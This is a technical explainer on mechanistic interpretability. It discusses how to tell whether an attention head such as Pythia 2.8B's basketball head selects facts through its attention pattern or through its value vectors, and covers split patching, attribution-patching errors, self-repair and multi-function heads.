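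Anthropic's team tried this on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, without changing the values, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the team also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, it needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect, probably because other heads normally compensate.

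This example resembles the basketball case because a head may combine a general tendency to attend to names with a narrower tendency to attend to one category. If L22H17 has a large term that pairs a constant part of the query with a basketball feature in the key, it attends to basketball players regardless of the rest of the prompt. If the largest term pairs a basketball feature in the query with one in the key, an earlier head such as L16H20 is probably influencing where L22H17 attends. Terms involving the question should be small if the head's attention doesn't depend on it.

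Kamath and colleagues note that the method explains the score at a single position but not how positions compete for attention. A baseball player's name could lose attention because its own score is low or because the resting position's score is high, so both scores need explaining. The features must also describe the residual stream well enough, or the remaining terms will dominate.

A related method finds the relevant directions by comparing queries and keys, without a trained autoencoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses it to split a head's query-key space into a few readable parts and to measure how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained. In some heads, parts of this space, which determines where the head attends, represent semantic categories. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco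 and Crovella, 2025) looks for small sets of directions that earlier components write and that cause a later head to attend to a token. Both methods could be applied to L22H17 and L19H24 to test whether any such direction represents a sport.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence of cause

Even a clear difference in attention between sports wouldn't show that the difference affects the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this objection to a 2019 dispute. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that the tokens with the most attention often weren't the most important, and that removing them frequently had little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one,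 which correctly describes what the model does. On that view, attention patterns can suggest what a head does, but confirming it requires an intervention.

One reason for the mismatch is that the vectors a head copies vary in length after the output matrix transforms them. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the opening marker, whose transformed vector has length 0.2, and 0.1 to "Jordan", whose transformed vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.18 and 0.5, so the name contributes more to the output despite receiving a ninth as much attention. Multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed vector corrects for this.

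A long vector may point in a direction unrelated to basketball, so length alone isn't enough to assess a sport head. Direct logit attribution gives a more relevant measure for each token by multiplying the attention weight by how much the vector raises the "basketball" logit. It doesn't show what the model would do if the attention changed.

Changing attention weights can strongly affect a model's answers. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention from two GPT-2 heads to the false answer in the prompt. These heads suppress the word they attend to. Multiplying their attention by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000 prompts. Moderate changes to other heads in the same layers had little effect. Multiplying the two heads' attention by a hundred reduced the number of true answers to 70 as the model's output broke down, so a direct test of attention works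 only if the change is small enough to avoid this.

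## Changing the pattern and the value separately

L22H17, the basketball head in Pythia 2.8B, has different attention weights and different value vectors for different athletes. To measure how much each difference contributes to the answer, a researcher can run the head with attention weights from one prompt and value vectors from another. Neither Google DeepMind nor Chughtai and colleagues ran this test on L22H17, but researchers have since run versions of it on other tasks.

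### The experiment

The test needs two prompts that differ only in the athlete, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". It has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts. For one head, record the attention weights from the last token and the value vector at every position.
2. Rerun the Jordan prompt with Ruth's attention weights and Jordan's value vectors. This is the pattern-only patch.
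3. Rerun it with Jordan's attention weights and Ruth's value vectors. This is the value-only patch.
4. Rerun it with Ruth's weights and Ruth's values, which gives the head the output it had on his prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the Ruth prompt, using Jordan's weights and values.

After each run, the researcher measures how far the logit difference between "basketball" and "baseball" has moved. In every case, the head's output has the form

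$$\text{out}(A, B) = \sum_j a_j^{A}\, v_j^{B}\, W_O$$

where $A$ is the athlete whose prompt supplies the attention weights $a_j$ and $B$ is the athlete whose prompt supplies the value vectors $v_j$. Two of the four combinations occur in ordinary runs, and the other two exist only in the experiment.

If the value account is right, the pattern-only patch should change almost nothing, because the head attends to both names in the same way, and the value-only patch should have the full effect. If the pattern account is right, the results should be reversed. If the joint account is right, both patches should have an effect, and the size of each effect should depend on which athlete's run the researcher starts from.

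Attention weights belong to positions, so the two names should have the same number of tokens. The researcher should also replace all the weights together, so that they still sum to one. A resting position that comes before the name has the same value vector in both runs. If the head divides its attention between the name and such a position, the pattern-only patch changes its push towards "basketball" by

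$$(a_{\text{Jordan}} - a_{\text{Ruth}})(g - r)$$

where $g$ is the push from the name at full attention and $r$ is the push from the resting position. The tokens after the name are different, because earlier heads may have copied the sport onto them. Patching the values at the name alone, and then at every position, shows how much of the effect comes from those later tokens.

A full pattern-only patch doesn't show whether the sport affected the attention through the key or the query. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, defines a narrower key patch. It recomputes a single head's attention scores using the query from the run being patched and the keys from the other run. In the basketball case, this would show how much of the change in attention starts at the athlete's name. The same paper's value patch keeps the original attention weights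 and replaces the values the head reads. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the replacement has to apply only to one head's calculation to avoid changing the other heads.

The result also depends on whether later layers can change in response to the patch. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, that make a model change its choice. Patching three heads that read the cue reversed 17 of 76 such changes. When the researchers held three later heads at their original outputs, the same patch reversed only one. The early heads therefore affected the model's choice almost entirely through the later ones. L22H17 writes directly to the output, so a researcher could first patch only this direct path, then let the change spread through the later layers.

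### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives Jordan's name an attention weight of 0.8 and Ruth's name a weight of 0.2. At full attention, Jordan's value vector would add 5 to the "basketball" logit and Ruth's would add 1. The head doesn't affect "baseball", and the resting position contributes nothing. The four combinations then add the following amounts to the logit difference:

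| | Jordan's values (push of 5) | Ruth's values (push of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's pattern (weight of 0.8) | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Ruth's pattern (weight of 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The contribution is 4.0 in Jordan's ordinary run and 0.2 in Ruth's, a gap of 3.8. In Jordan's run, the value-only patch lowers the contribution by 3.2, to 0.8, and the pattern-only patch lowers it by 3.0, to 1.0. In Ruth's run, Jordan's values alone add 0.8, and Jordan's pattern alone adds 0.6.

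The effects differ between the two starting points because the head multiplies weight and push. Better values do little for Ruth while the head barely attends to his name. The interaction measures this dependence:

$$4.0 - 0.8 - 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.4$$

Jordan's values alone account for 0.8 of the 3.8 gap, and his pattern alone accounts for 0.6. The remaining 2.4 appears only when the head has both. It equals the difference in weight multiplied by the difference in push, 0.6 × 4.

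Starting from Jordan's run, the patches attribute 84 per cent of the gap to the values and 79 per cent to the pattern, a total of 163 per cent. Starting from Ruth's run, the figures are 21 and 16 per cent. Averaging the two directions gives 2.0 for the values and 1.8 for the pattern. These add up to the full gap of 3.8, but only because averaging assigns half of the interaction to each side, and nothing in the head determines that split. A researcher could also divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. Jordan's output is 20 times Ruth's, from a push five times as large and a weight four times as large, so this method gives 54 per cent to the values and 46 per cent to the pattern.

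The averages can also make very different heads look the same. A second head could have attention weights of 0.95 for Jordan and 0.65 for Ruth, with pushes of 7.25 and 4.75. It would add about 6.9 to the "basketball" logit for Jordan and 3.1 for Ruth. The gap would again be 3.8, with averages of 2.0 for the values and 1.8 for the pattern. Yet this head isn't a narrow basketball head, because it also pushes strongly towards "basketball" for Ruth, a baseball player.

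For this reason, a study should report all four outputs so that readers can calculate the separate effects and the interaction. It should also report their spread over many pairs of athletes, because an average could mix pairs that differ mainly in attention with pairs that differ mainly in value. Patching between two basketball players gives a useful baseline, because it shows how much the output changes when the names differ but the sport doesn't.

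### Patches that predict a particular answer

When a pattern-only patch lowers the score for "basketball", the cause might be general disruption. The evidence is stronger if each patch should produce its own answer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses this design to test looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times, on following links between letters. In one prompt, the model starts at C, which leads to D. In the other, it starts at A, which leads to B, but the prompt also contains a link from C to E.

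Giving the second run the attention patterns from the first should make it look up C, but it keeps its own values, so it should find E. Replacing the whole head output should instead bring over D. Patching the patterns produced E in 77.8 per cent of cases in one model and 71.1 per cent in the other, while patching the outputs produced D in 80.9 and 93.8 per cent. General disruption would be unlikely to favour E after one patch and D after the other.

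*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies a simpler version of the idea. The researchers altered a model's internal state at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. They then forced certain attention heads to attend only to a different position, without directly changing the value vectors. All three models most often named this new position, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

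This kind of test needs a prompt that mentions two athletes, such as Jordan and Ruth, because with one athlete a new pattern can only make the head read more or less from the same name. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes a suitable intervention, which swaps the keys of two important tokens within one number sequence and leaves their values in place. If a researcher swapped the two athletes' keys and L22H17 then attended to Ruth's name, its output would show what the head writes for a baseball player when it attends to him as strongly as to Jordan.

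### Split patches in Pythia-410M

Li, Khargonekar and Shen patched the pattern and the value separately and scored each in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, published in October 2026. They studied how the number of times a symbol appears affects a model's choice between two words. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, all of them B or C, followed by 50 copies of A, and then asks for either "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how far the logit difference between the words moved when they changed the prompt from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They call this shift the count effect, and they measured it for four orders of the symbols.

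In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, they searched for small sets of heads that caused the count effect. Removing the outputs of these sets removed 65.5 to 91.6 per cent of it. They also replaced the outputs with averages from the other condition and scored how well this reproduced the count effect:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the count effect and $\Gamma$ is the change that the patch produces. A score of one means that the patch reproduces the effect exactly, and the score falls if the patch does too little or too much. After choosing the sets, the researchers patched only the pattern or only the values of representative heads:

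| Order of the symbols | Count effect | Match for all chosen heads, whole output | Heads in the split test | Pattern-only match | Value-only match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 0.97 (1 head) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 0.91 (3 heads) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3.18 | 0.82 (about 7 heads) | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Cs first | 1.97 | 0.76 (12 heads) | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

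For three of the four orders, the value-only patch reproduced much more of the count effect than the pattern-only patch did. When the Cs came first, both patches had a large effect, and the pattern-only score was slightly higher.

The task helps explain why the values matter so much. When the number of Bs rises, many positions that held a C now hold a B. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 200 symbols would therefore read more from Bs without any change in its attention pattern. The chosen heads attended broadly to the symbols in the alternating and random orders.

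Comparing attention on Bs and Cs can also mislead, because attention on Bs rises automatically when there are more of them. With the Bs first, attention on Bs rose by 0.42 more than attention on Cs, but this does not by itself show a change in pattern. The pattern-only patch avoids this problem by comparing weights position by position, and it reproduced only about a third of the count effect.

Li and colleagues say that the two scores don't provide an additive decomposition. With the Bs first, they add up to 1.23, although the whole output of the same head scores 0.97. The paper's main scores average both patching directions. If the split scores do too, the interaction between pattern and value in a plain product can't explain the excess, because averaging makes the two effects add up to the head's whole effect. Later layers may respond nonlinearly to the patches.

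The scores for the order with the Cs first are harder to interpret. When the search had chosen three heads for this order, patching their whole outputs gave a match of only 0.40, but the group of three heads in the split test scored 0.72 for pattern and 0.61 for value. For heads that write straight to the output, neither part of an effect should be so much larger than the whole. The mixed result therefore needs confirmation before anyone uses it as an example of the joint account.

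Li and colleagues found similar effects for whole outputs in other Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion weights, in GPT-2 and in Qwen3-4B-Base, but they report split patches only for Pythia-410M. They also tested short reports in English, such as "the item is open". Removing eight heads chosen using the symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. That test removed whole outputs, so it did not separate the effects of pattern and value in ordinary language.

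None of this work concerns stored facts about athletes. The model can read a B or a C directly from the prompt, but it has to look up Jordan's sport before a head can copy it. The results show that split patches can distinguish heads that depend mainly on their values from heads that may depend on both their values and their attention patterns, but they don't show which kind L22H17 is.

### Scaling a head's values

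Earlier interventions on factual recall changed values or attention without taking replacements from another prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question, such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They made 62,992 prompts by combining 248 countries with other countries' capitals. The model could answer with the city in the prompt or the capital it had learned in training.

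The researchers used direct logit attribution to find a "memory head" that promoted the true capital, and multiplied its value vectors by a constant. In Pythia 1.4B, this was head 7 in layer 15. Before the intervention, the model gave the city in the prompt 26 per cent of the time and the true capital 43 per cent of the time. With a negative constant, it gave the city in the prompt 86.2 per cent of the time and the true capital 4 per cent of the time.

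Despite the focus on value vectors, this experiment can't separate the accounts. If $\alpha$ is the constant, then

$$\sum_j a_j (\alpha v_j) W_O = \alpha \sum_j a_j v_j W_O$$

Scaling all of a head's values by $\alpha$ scales its whole output by $\alpha$, and multiplying all its attention weights by $\alpha$ would have done the same. The experiment therefore shows that the head matters for this task, but not whether its values or its attention make it useful for a particular country.

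The size of the effect also needs careful interpretation, because a negative constant reverses the head's output rather than just switching it off, and because the form of the answers changed. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92 per cent of those gave the city in the prompt. Part of the increase may therefore come from the model copying the first sentence more closely. Strengthening the memory head had a smaller effect, raising true answers only from 43 to 50 per cent.

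Yu and colleagues then tried the same heads and constants on CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of facts. The shares of true answers and of answers from the prompt both fell, and the model gave more answers that were neither. This suggests that the memory head specialises in geography. Its weights support that, since many of the words its OV circuit promotes most are names of places and nationalities. In Pythia 2.8B, the memory head was L17H17, the country head that Chughtai and colleagues also studied. But the words that the OV circuit promotes don't show whether the head attends more to countries than to other subjects.

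### Raising single attention weights

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, changed attention instead. Their prompts took the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96 per cent of 10,000 such prompts with the false answer. The researchers found two heads that favoured the true answer, L10H7 and L11H10, and multiplied their attention from the last token to "Google" by five. This reduced the share of false answers to 50 per cent. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads reduced it from 70 to 50 per cent.

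The two GPT-2 heads suppress the word they attend to, as in the experiment by Campregher and colleagues, so more attention to "Google" favours "Apple". They don't retrieve "Apple" from the word "iPhone". When the researchers removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent.

This intervention changes only the pattern, so it shows that attention to one token can affect the answer while the values stay the same. But all three accounts predict this, because raising the attention weight strengthens any effect the value vector has on the answer. To test whether attention makes a head selective, Ortu and colleagues would have needed to use the weights the head gives to subjects of another category.

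Multiplying a finished weight also takes the head outside its normal range. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5, while the weights on all the other tokens stay as they were, so the total is well above one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* avoids this by adding $\log \lambda$ to the attention score before the softmax. The new weight is

$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{1 - a + \lambda a}$$

With $\lambda = 5$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.83 and the other weights shrink so that the total stays 1. This is closer to the effect of a stronger match between query and key. But it still measures how the answer changes with more attention, and doesn't show that the model attends differently to different categories.

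Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. The original prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew, but they found that GPT-2 ranked the right answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the prompts more strictly, the main findings held in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. Multiplying the two weights in GPT-2 raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent.

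The results were much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. One head clearly promoted the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over several heads. The researchers tried switching off the first head and, separately, multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most strongly promoted the true answer. True answers rose only from 15 to 22 per cent. Llama's heads may be less specialised, or direct logit attribution may have missed the specialised ones.

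The effect in GPT-2 also depended on what the prompt was about. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many of their subjects contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Raising the two weights made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories: cars, computers and the internet. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that different domains activate different heads. Their test doesn't show whether the heads attend differently in other domains or read something different. Distinguishing the two would require patching the pattern and the value separately between domains.

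Models may also differ in how much they rely on attention for the same task. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models choosing between what an image shows and what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the relevant heads gave the image 0.19 to 0.24 more attention when the answer followed the image. In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the image strongly and almost equally whether the answer followed the image or training. The difference in PaliGemma may lie in the values, but its heads could also shift attention from one part of the image to another without changing the total. A pattern-only patch would include any such shift.

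## What makes the two effects hard to tell apart

Split patches on a head such as L22H17 give one number for the attention pattern and another for the values. Either number can be wrong for reasons unrelated to basketball, and some of these errors systematically favour one explanation.

### Keys and values share an input

A head computes its key and its value at "Jordan" from the same residual stream. If a researcher replaces that stream with the one from "Ruth", both change, so the drop in the "basketball" logit doesn't show which of them mattered.

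Replacing a single earlier component's output at the name has the same drawback. L16H20's output at the name feeds into both the keys and the values of later heads, and Google DeepMind traced only the values. L16H20 also writes the sport at the end of the prompt, so removing it everywhere could change L22H17's key, value and query at once.

A shared input makes attention and push rise and fall together across athletes. A researcher can test for one by weakening the basketball signal at the name. Suppose a head gives the name a weight of 0.5 and a push of 4, so it adds 2.0 to the "basketball" logit. Halving the signal halves the push to 2. If attention doesn't depend on the signal, the contribution falls to 1.0. If the weaker signal also lowers the attention score by 1, the weight falls to 0.27 and the contribution to 0.54. A fall of much more than half therefore suggests that the key also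 depends on the signal. The test doesn't work for a head that already attends almost entirely to the name, because its weight hardly changes.

A cleaner method gives the head two copies of the residual stream at the name, one for computing the key and one for the value, and edits only one of them. The head computes its query from a third copy, taken at the end of the prompt. L16H20's output can be original or replaced in each copy, which gives eight combinations to run.

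Gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of a change from the local slope, can also count a shared input twice. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient method predicts a fall of 360 because it adds 180 for the route through the query and 180 for the route through the key. They correct this by dividing by two, and they do the same where attention weights multiply values. Halving gives the right total here, but it splits the credit equally by convention, so it can't show whether the pattern account or the value account is right.

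### Attention that leaves the name goes somewhere else

When a head attends less to the name, the weight usually moves to a resting position, where the value vector may be short but needn't be zero. Suppose that at full attention the name pushes "basketball" up by 2 and the resting position pushes it down by 1. Moving the weight on the name from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the head's contribution from 1.4 to −0.4, a fall of 1.8. Only 1.2 comes from the name, and the other 0.6 comes from the resting position.

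The formula for the pattern-only patch accounts for this by subtracting the resting position's push from the name's push, which gives 3 here. A name with zero push would still raise "basketball" if the head would otherwise have attended to a position that lowers it.

Attention can also move to a token that carries the same information. Edin and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens doesn't change the output, because its weight moves to the other one, but removing both scores does. They call this shift attention self-repair and report that it occurred in all the models they tested.

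In the basketball case, earlier heads sometimes copy the athlete's sport to the token "sport". If a later head attends to both "Jordan" and "sport", changing only the key at "Jordan" could leave the answer unchanged and make attention look irrelevant. Replacing the keys at every position from the name onwards, or blocking the earlier copying, avoids this false negative.

Gradients miss such cases too. If $z$ is the "basketball" logit and $s_j$ is the attention score at position $j$, then

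$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k (g_j - g_k)$$

where $g_j$ stands for the slope of the logit with respect to the weight at position $j$, which equals the push for a head that writes straight to the output. The gradient is close to zero if all the tokens with large weights push equally. It is also close to zero if one token has nearly all the weight, because every other $a_k$ is then tiny.

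### Saturated attention misleads gradient estimates

Researchers use gradients because patching every component takes too many runs. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching often missed important keys and queries. They traced many of these misses to saturated attention, where the softmax curve is nearly flat.

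An example with two tokens shows the size of the error. Let the resting position have an attention score of 0. The name has a score of 6 when the athlete is Jordan, so its weight is 0.998. Ruth's key would give it a score of 0 and a weight of 0.5. The table gives the change in weight according to each method, starting from either athlete's prompt:

| Method | From Jordan to Ruth | From Ruth to Jordan |
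|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the softmax | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Gradient | −0.015 | +1.50 |
| Gradient with one correction for curvature | −0.059 | +1.50 |
| Six smaller steps, each with that correction | −0.49 | +0.50 |

If the name's push is 4 and the resting position's is zero, the new key lowers the "basketball" logit by about 2.0, but the gradient at Jordan's prompt predicts a fall of only 0.06. The gradient at Ruth's prompt overestimates the change, predicting an attention weight of 2 even though weights cannot exceed 1.

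This error affects only the estimated effect of attention. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output is linear in its values, so a gradient predicts the direct effect of new values almost exactly. Attribution patching will therefore make a head that attends very strongly to Jordan look as if it depends mainly on its values, even if its attention drops sharply for baseball players.

Kramár and colleagues solve the problem by recomputing the softmax with the new key or query and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components.

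Later work attributes more of the error to the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of individual MLP neurons' activation functions with the curvature of the whole network's response. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local corrections, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. But their argument about local curvature is clearest for MLP neurons, and a key that feeds a saturated softmax can still have a large local error.

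Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the curvature correction by that of the original estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the two-token example, going from Jordan to Ruth gives a score of about 3, so the method would flag the problem. A single curvature correction doesn't fix the estimate, because at Jordan's score both the slope and the curvature of the softmax are small. Splitting the change into several steps works much better but takes more computation. These estimates are mainly useful for searching a whole model, since a researcher can run the patches themselves for a few heads such as L22H17.

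### Later layers respond to the change

Actual patches avoid the gradient problem but can change how later layers behave. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall and found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated for it. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the model's most likely word, so part of a head's contribution may disappear even in normal operation.

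Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They measured compensation as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. In Pythia-1B, compensation was usually partial, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the removed effect. For one head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

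Such uneven compensation could reverse a comparison between pattern and value. Suppose the pattern-only and value-only patches each lower the direct effect by 1.0, but later layers restore 0.7 after the pattern patch and 0.2 after the value patch. The total effects are 0.3 and 0.8, so the head appears to depend mostly on its values. Measuring both the direct and total effects reveals the discrepancy.

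A similar reaction occurs in ordinary runs of many models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where zero means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. The correction also grew when the researchers strengthened the previous layer's contribution. A gap between a head's direct and total effects is therefore not always a response to damage, since the next layer may remove part of what the head writes in undamaged runs too. This correction was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and the study didn't include Pythia.

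Opposing effects also make gradient estimates fragile. Suppose a head directly adds 1.5 to a logit and later layers subtract 1.4 in response, leaving 0.1. If an estimate overstates the response by 7 per cent, the total is almost zero and the search misses the head. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This helps find heads that a search would otherwise miss, but the average no longer directly measures the head's effect.

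### Normalization rescales everything else

Some compensation involves no other head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head whose output affects only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right word's logit:

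$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S'$ is the scaling factor after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With an invented logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears although no other component has changed its output. A logit difference between two sports suffers less. If that difference starts at 3, the same removal changes it by 0.06 − 0.51, or −0.45.

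Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Its size depends on what replaces the head's output. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text reduced the scaling factor on 91 per cent of these tokens. The figure was 99 per cent with the head's average output and 100 per cent with zeros.

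For split patches, rescaling might hide more of the pattern effect than of the value effect. Sending attention to a resting position with a short value vector makes the head's output shorter, while swapping one athlete's value vector for another's may leave its length about the same. Nobody has tested this for L22H17. A researcher can remove the difference by fixing the scaling factor at its original value, and can then let the factor vary in a second run to see how much rescaling matters.

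The model also normalizes the stream at the name before a head computes its key and value. An earlier component that writes a large vector unrelated to sport therefore weakens the basketball signal in both, so removing that component could change both L22H17's attention and its push. Holding the normalization scale fixed at the head's input as well would rule this out.

### Patched states that the model may never reach

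Combining Jordan's attention weights with Ruth's values can produce a head output that never occurs in ordinary text. This is especially likely if attention and values depend on the same basketball signal, because strong attention would then almost always come with values that push the output strongly toward basketball.

Forcing L22H17 to attend fully to Ruth shows what it would write in that situation, but not whether that output matters in normal use. If the head always gives baseball players little weight, there has been little training pressure to correct what it would write about them at full attention. Later layers may also respond abnormally to an unfamiliar output, which would distort the total effect.

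Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution using only replacement activations recorded on another real prompt, which rules out zeros and averages. A split patch meets this condition for the attention weights and the value vectors separately, but not for their combination.

Ordinary runs for some athletes may already provide the missing combination of high attention and a baseball player's values. Google DeepMind found that L22H17 mattered for certain baseball players, and any of them to whom the head attends strongly would provide it. A patched run for Ruth would be more credible if it gave a similar result. Researchers could also move the attention weight from Jordan's level to Ruth's in small steps and look for sudden jumps. Measuring only the direct path helps too, because it excludes the effects of later layers and the final calculation is nearly linear.

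### Heads with several functions

All these tests assume that a head does one thing. Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from CounterFact through Pythia 2.8B and looked at which words some of the important heads promoted most strongly. They labelled the categories by hand:

| Head | Categories | Examples of promoted words |
|---|---|---|
| L21H9 | Hedonism, wealth, sport and violence | stock, beer, tennis, gun |
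| L22H15 | Communication and sports | television, payment, football |
| L13H31 | Locations, positions and places | towns, headquarters, venue |
| L17H17 | Countries, ethnicities and politicians | Arizona, Indian, Poland |

The overlap is sometimes accidental. L13H31 is a relation head for sports as well as countries, perhaps because a word such as "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". L18H25 promotes words for transport and things people consume, but it was among the more important mixed heads for questions about sports and countries, apparently because "golf" is also a car and "track" is also a railway term.

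A head has only one attention pattern, which all of its functions share. L21H9 might therefore attend more to one athlete than another because of an association with fighting, while a test limited to three sports would measure only how much the head promotes "basketball". Something other than sport could then explain why the head attends differently to basketball and baseball players. To check for this, researchers would need to compare athletes who play different sports but are matched on other associations, and to run the head on text that doesn't mention athletes.

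### Functions spread over several heads

The reverse problem arises when several heads share a function. In the two-head example by Chughtai and colleagues, a question about sport activates both heads, X and Y, a question about country activates only X, and a question about league activates only Y.

Studied alone, X looks like a country head that suppresses leagues. But removing it from the sport question makes the model output the league, because only Y's scores remain (1 for sport, −2 for country and 2 for league). Patching a single head is just as misleading. If a researcher runs the country question with Y's attention pattern from the league question, both heads are active and the model outputs the sport, which is the correct answer to neither question. To get the league, the researcher must replace both heads' patterns. The values stay the same throughout, so the changes in output come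 entirely from attention, but a study of one head at a time could miss this.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that shared functions could explain why, in other tasks, some heads supply the right name and others suppress it. The two groups might form a single unit, although recall in Pythia 2.8B didn't turn out to work this way. The problem is milder for basketball, where L16H20, L21H9 and L22H17 all promote the sport, so later heads can hide the effect of changing an earlier one. Patching these heads both individually and as a group would show how much they overlap, though a group result might mix heads that select through attention with heads that select through values.

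### Splitting a head into smaller parts

If a head is too large a unit, researchers can divide its weight matrices. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the OV circuit, leaving out constants, this gives

$$x\, W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

Each part measures how far the stream $x$ points along one direction, $u_k$, and writes along another, $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The researchers split the QK matrix the same way. They then give every part a mask between zero and one and adjust the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few parts as possible.

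The method was tested on choosing the right name, choosing a gendered pronoun and completing a number comparison. A small share of the parts closely reproduced the model's behaviour, and heads known for copying names contained several overlapping functions. None of these tasks involves recalling a fact such as an athlete's sport.

Splitting the OV matrix of L22H17 into parts might separate the part that writes "basketball" for Jordan from whatever writes "court" and "serve" for Roger Federer. This would make the values easier to interpret, because the contributions of the OV parts add up once the attention weights are fixed.

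QK parts add up in the attention score, but the softmax turns the scores into a single set of weights, so no part has an independent share of the attention weight. Suppose two parts each add 3 to the name's score, and the resting position's score is 0. Removing either part lowers the name's weight only from 0.998 to 0.953, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. Every OV part uses these same weights, so the method can't give the basketball part its own attention pattern.

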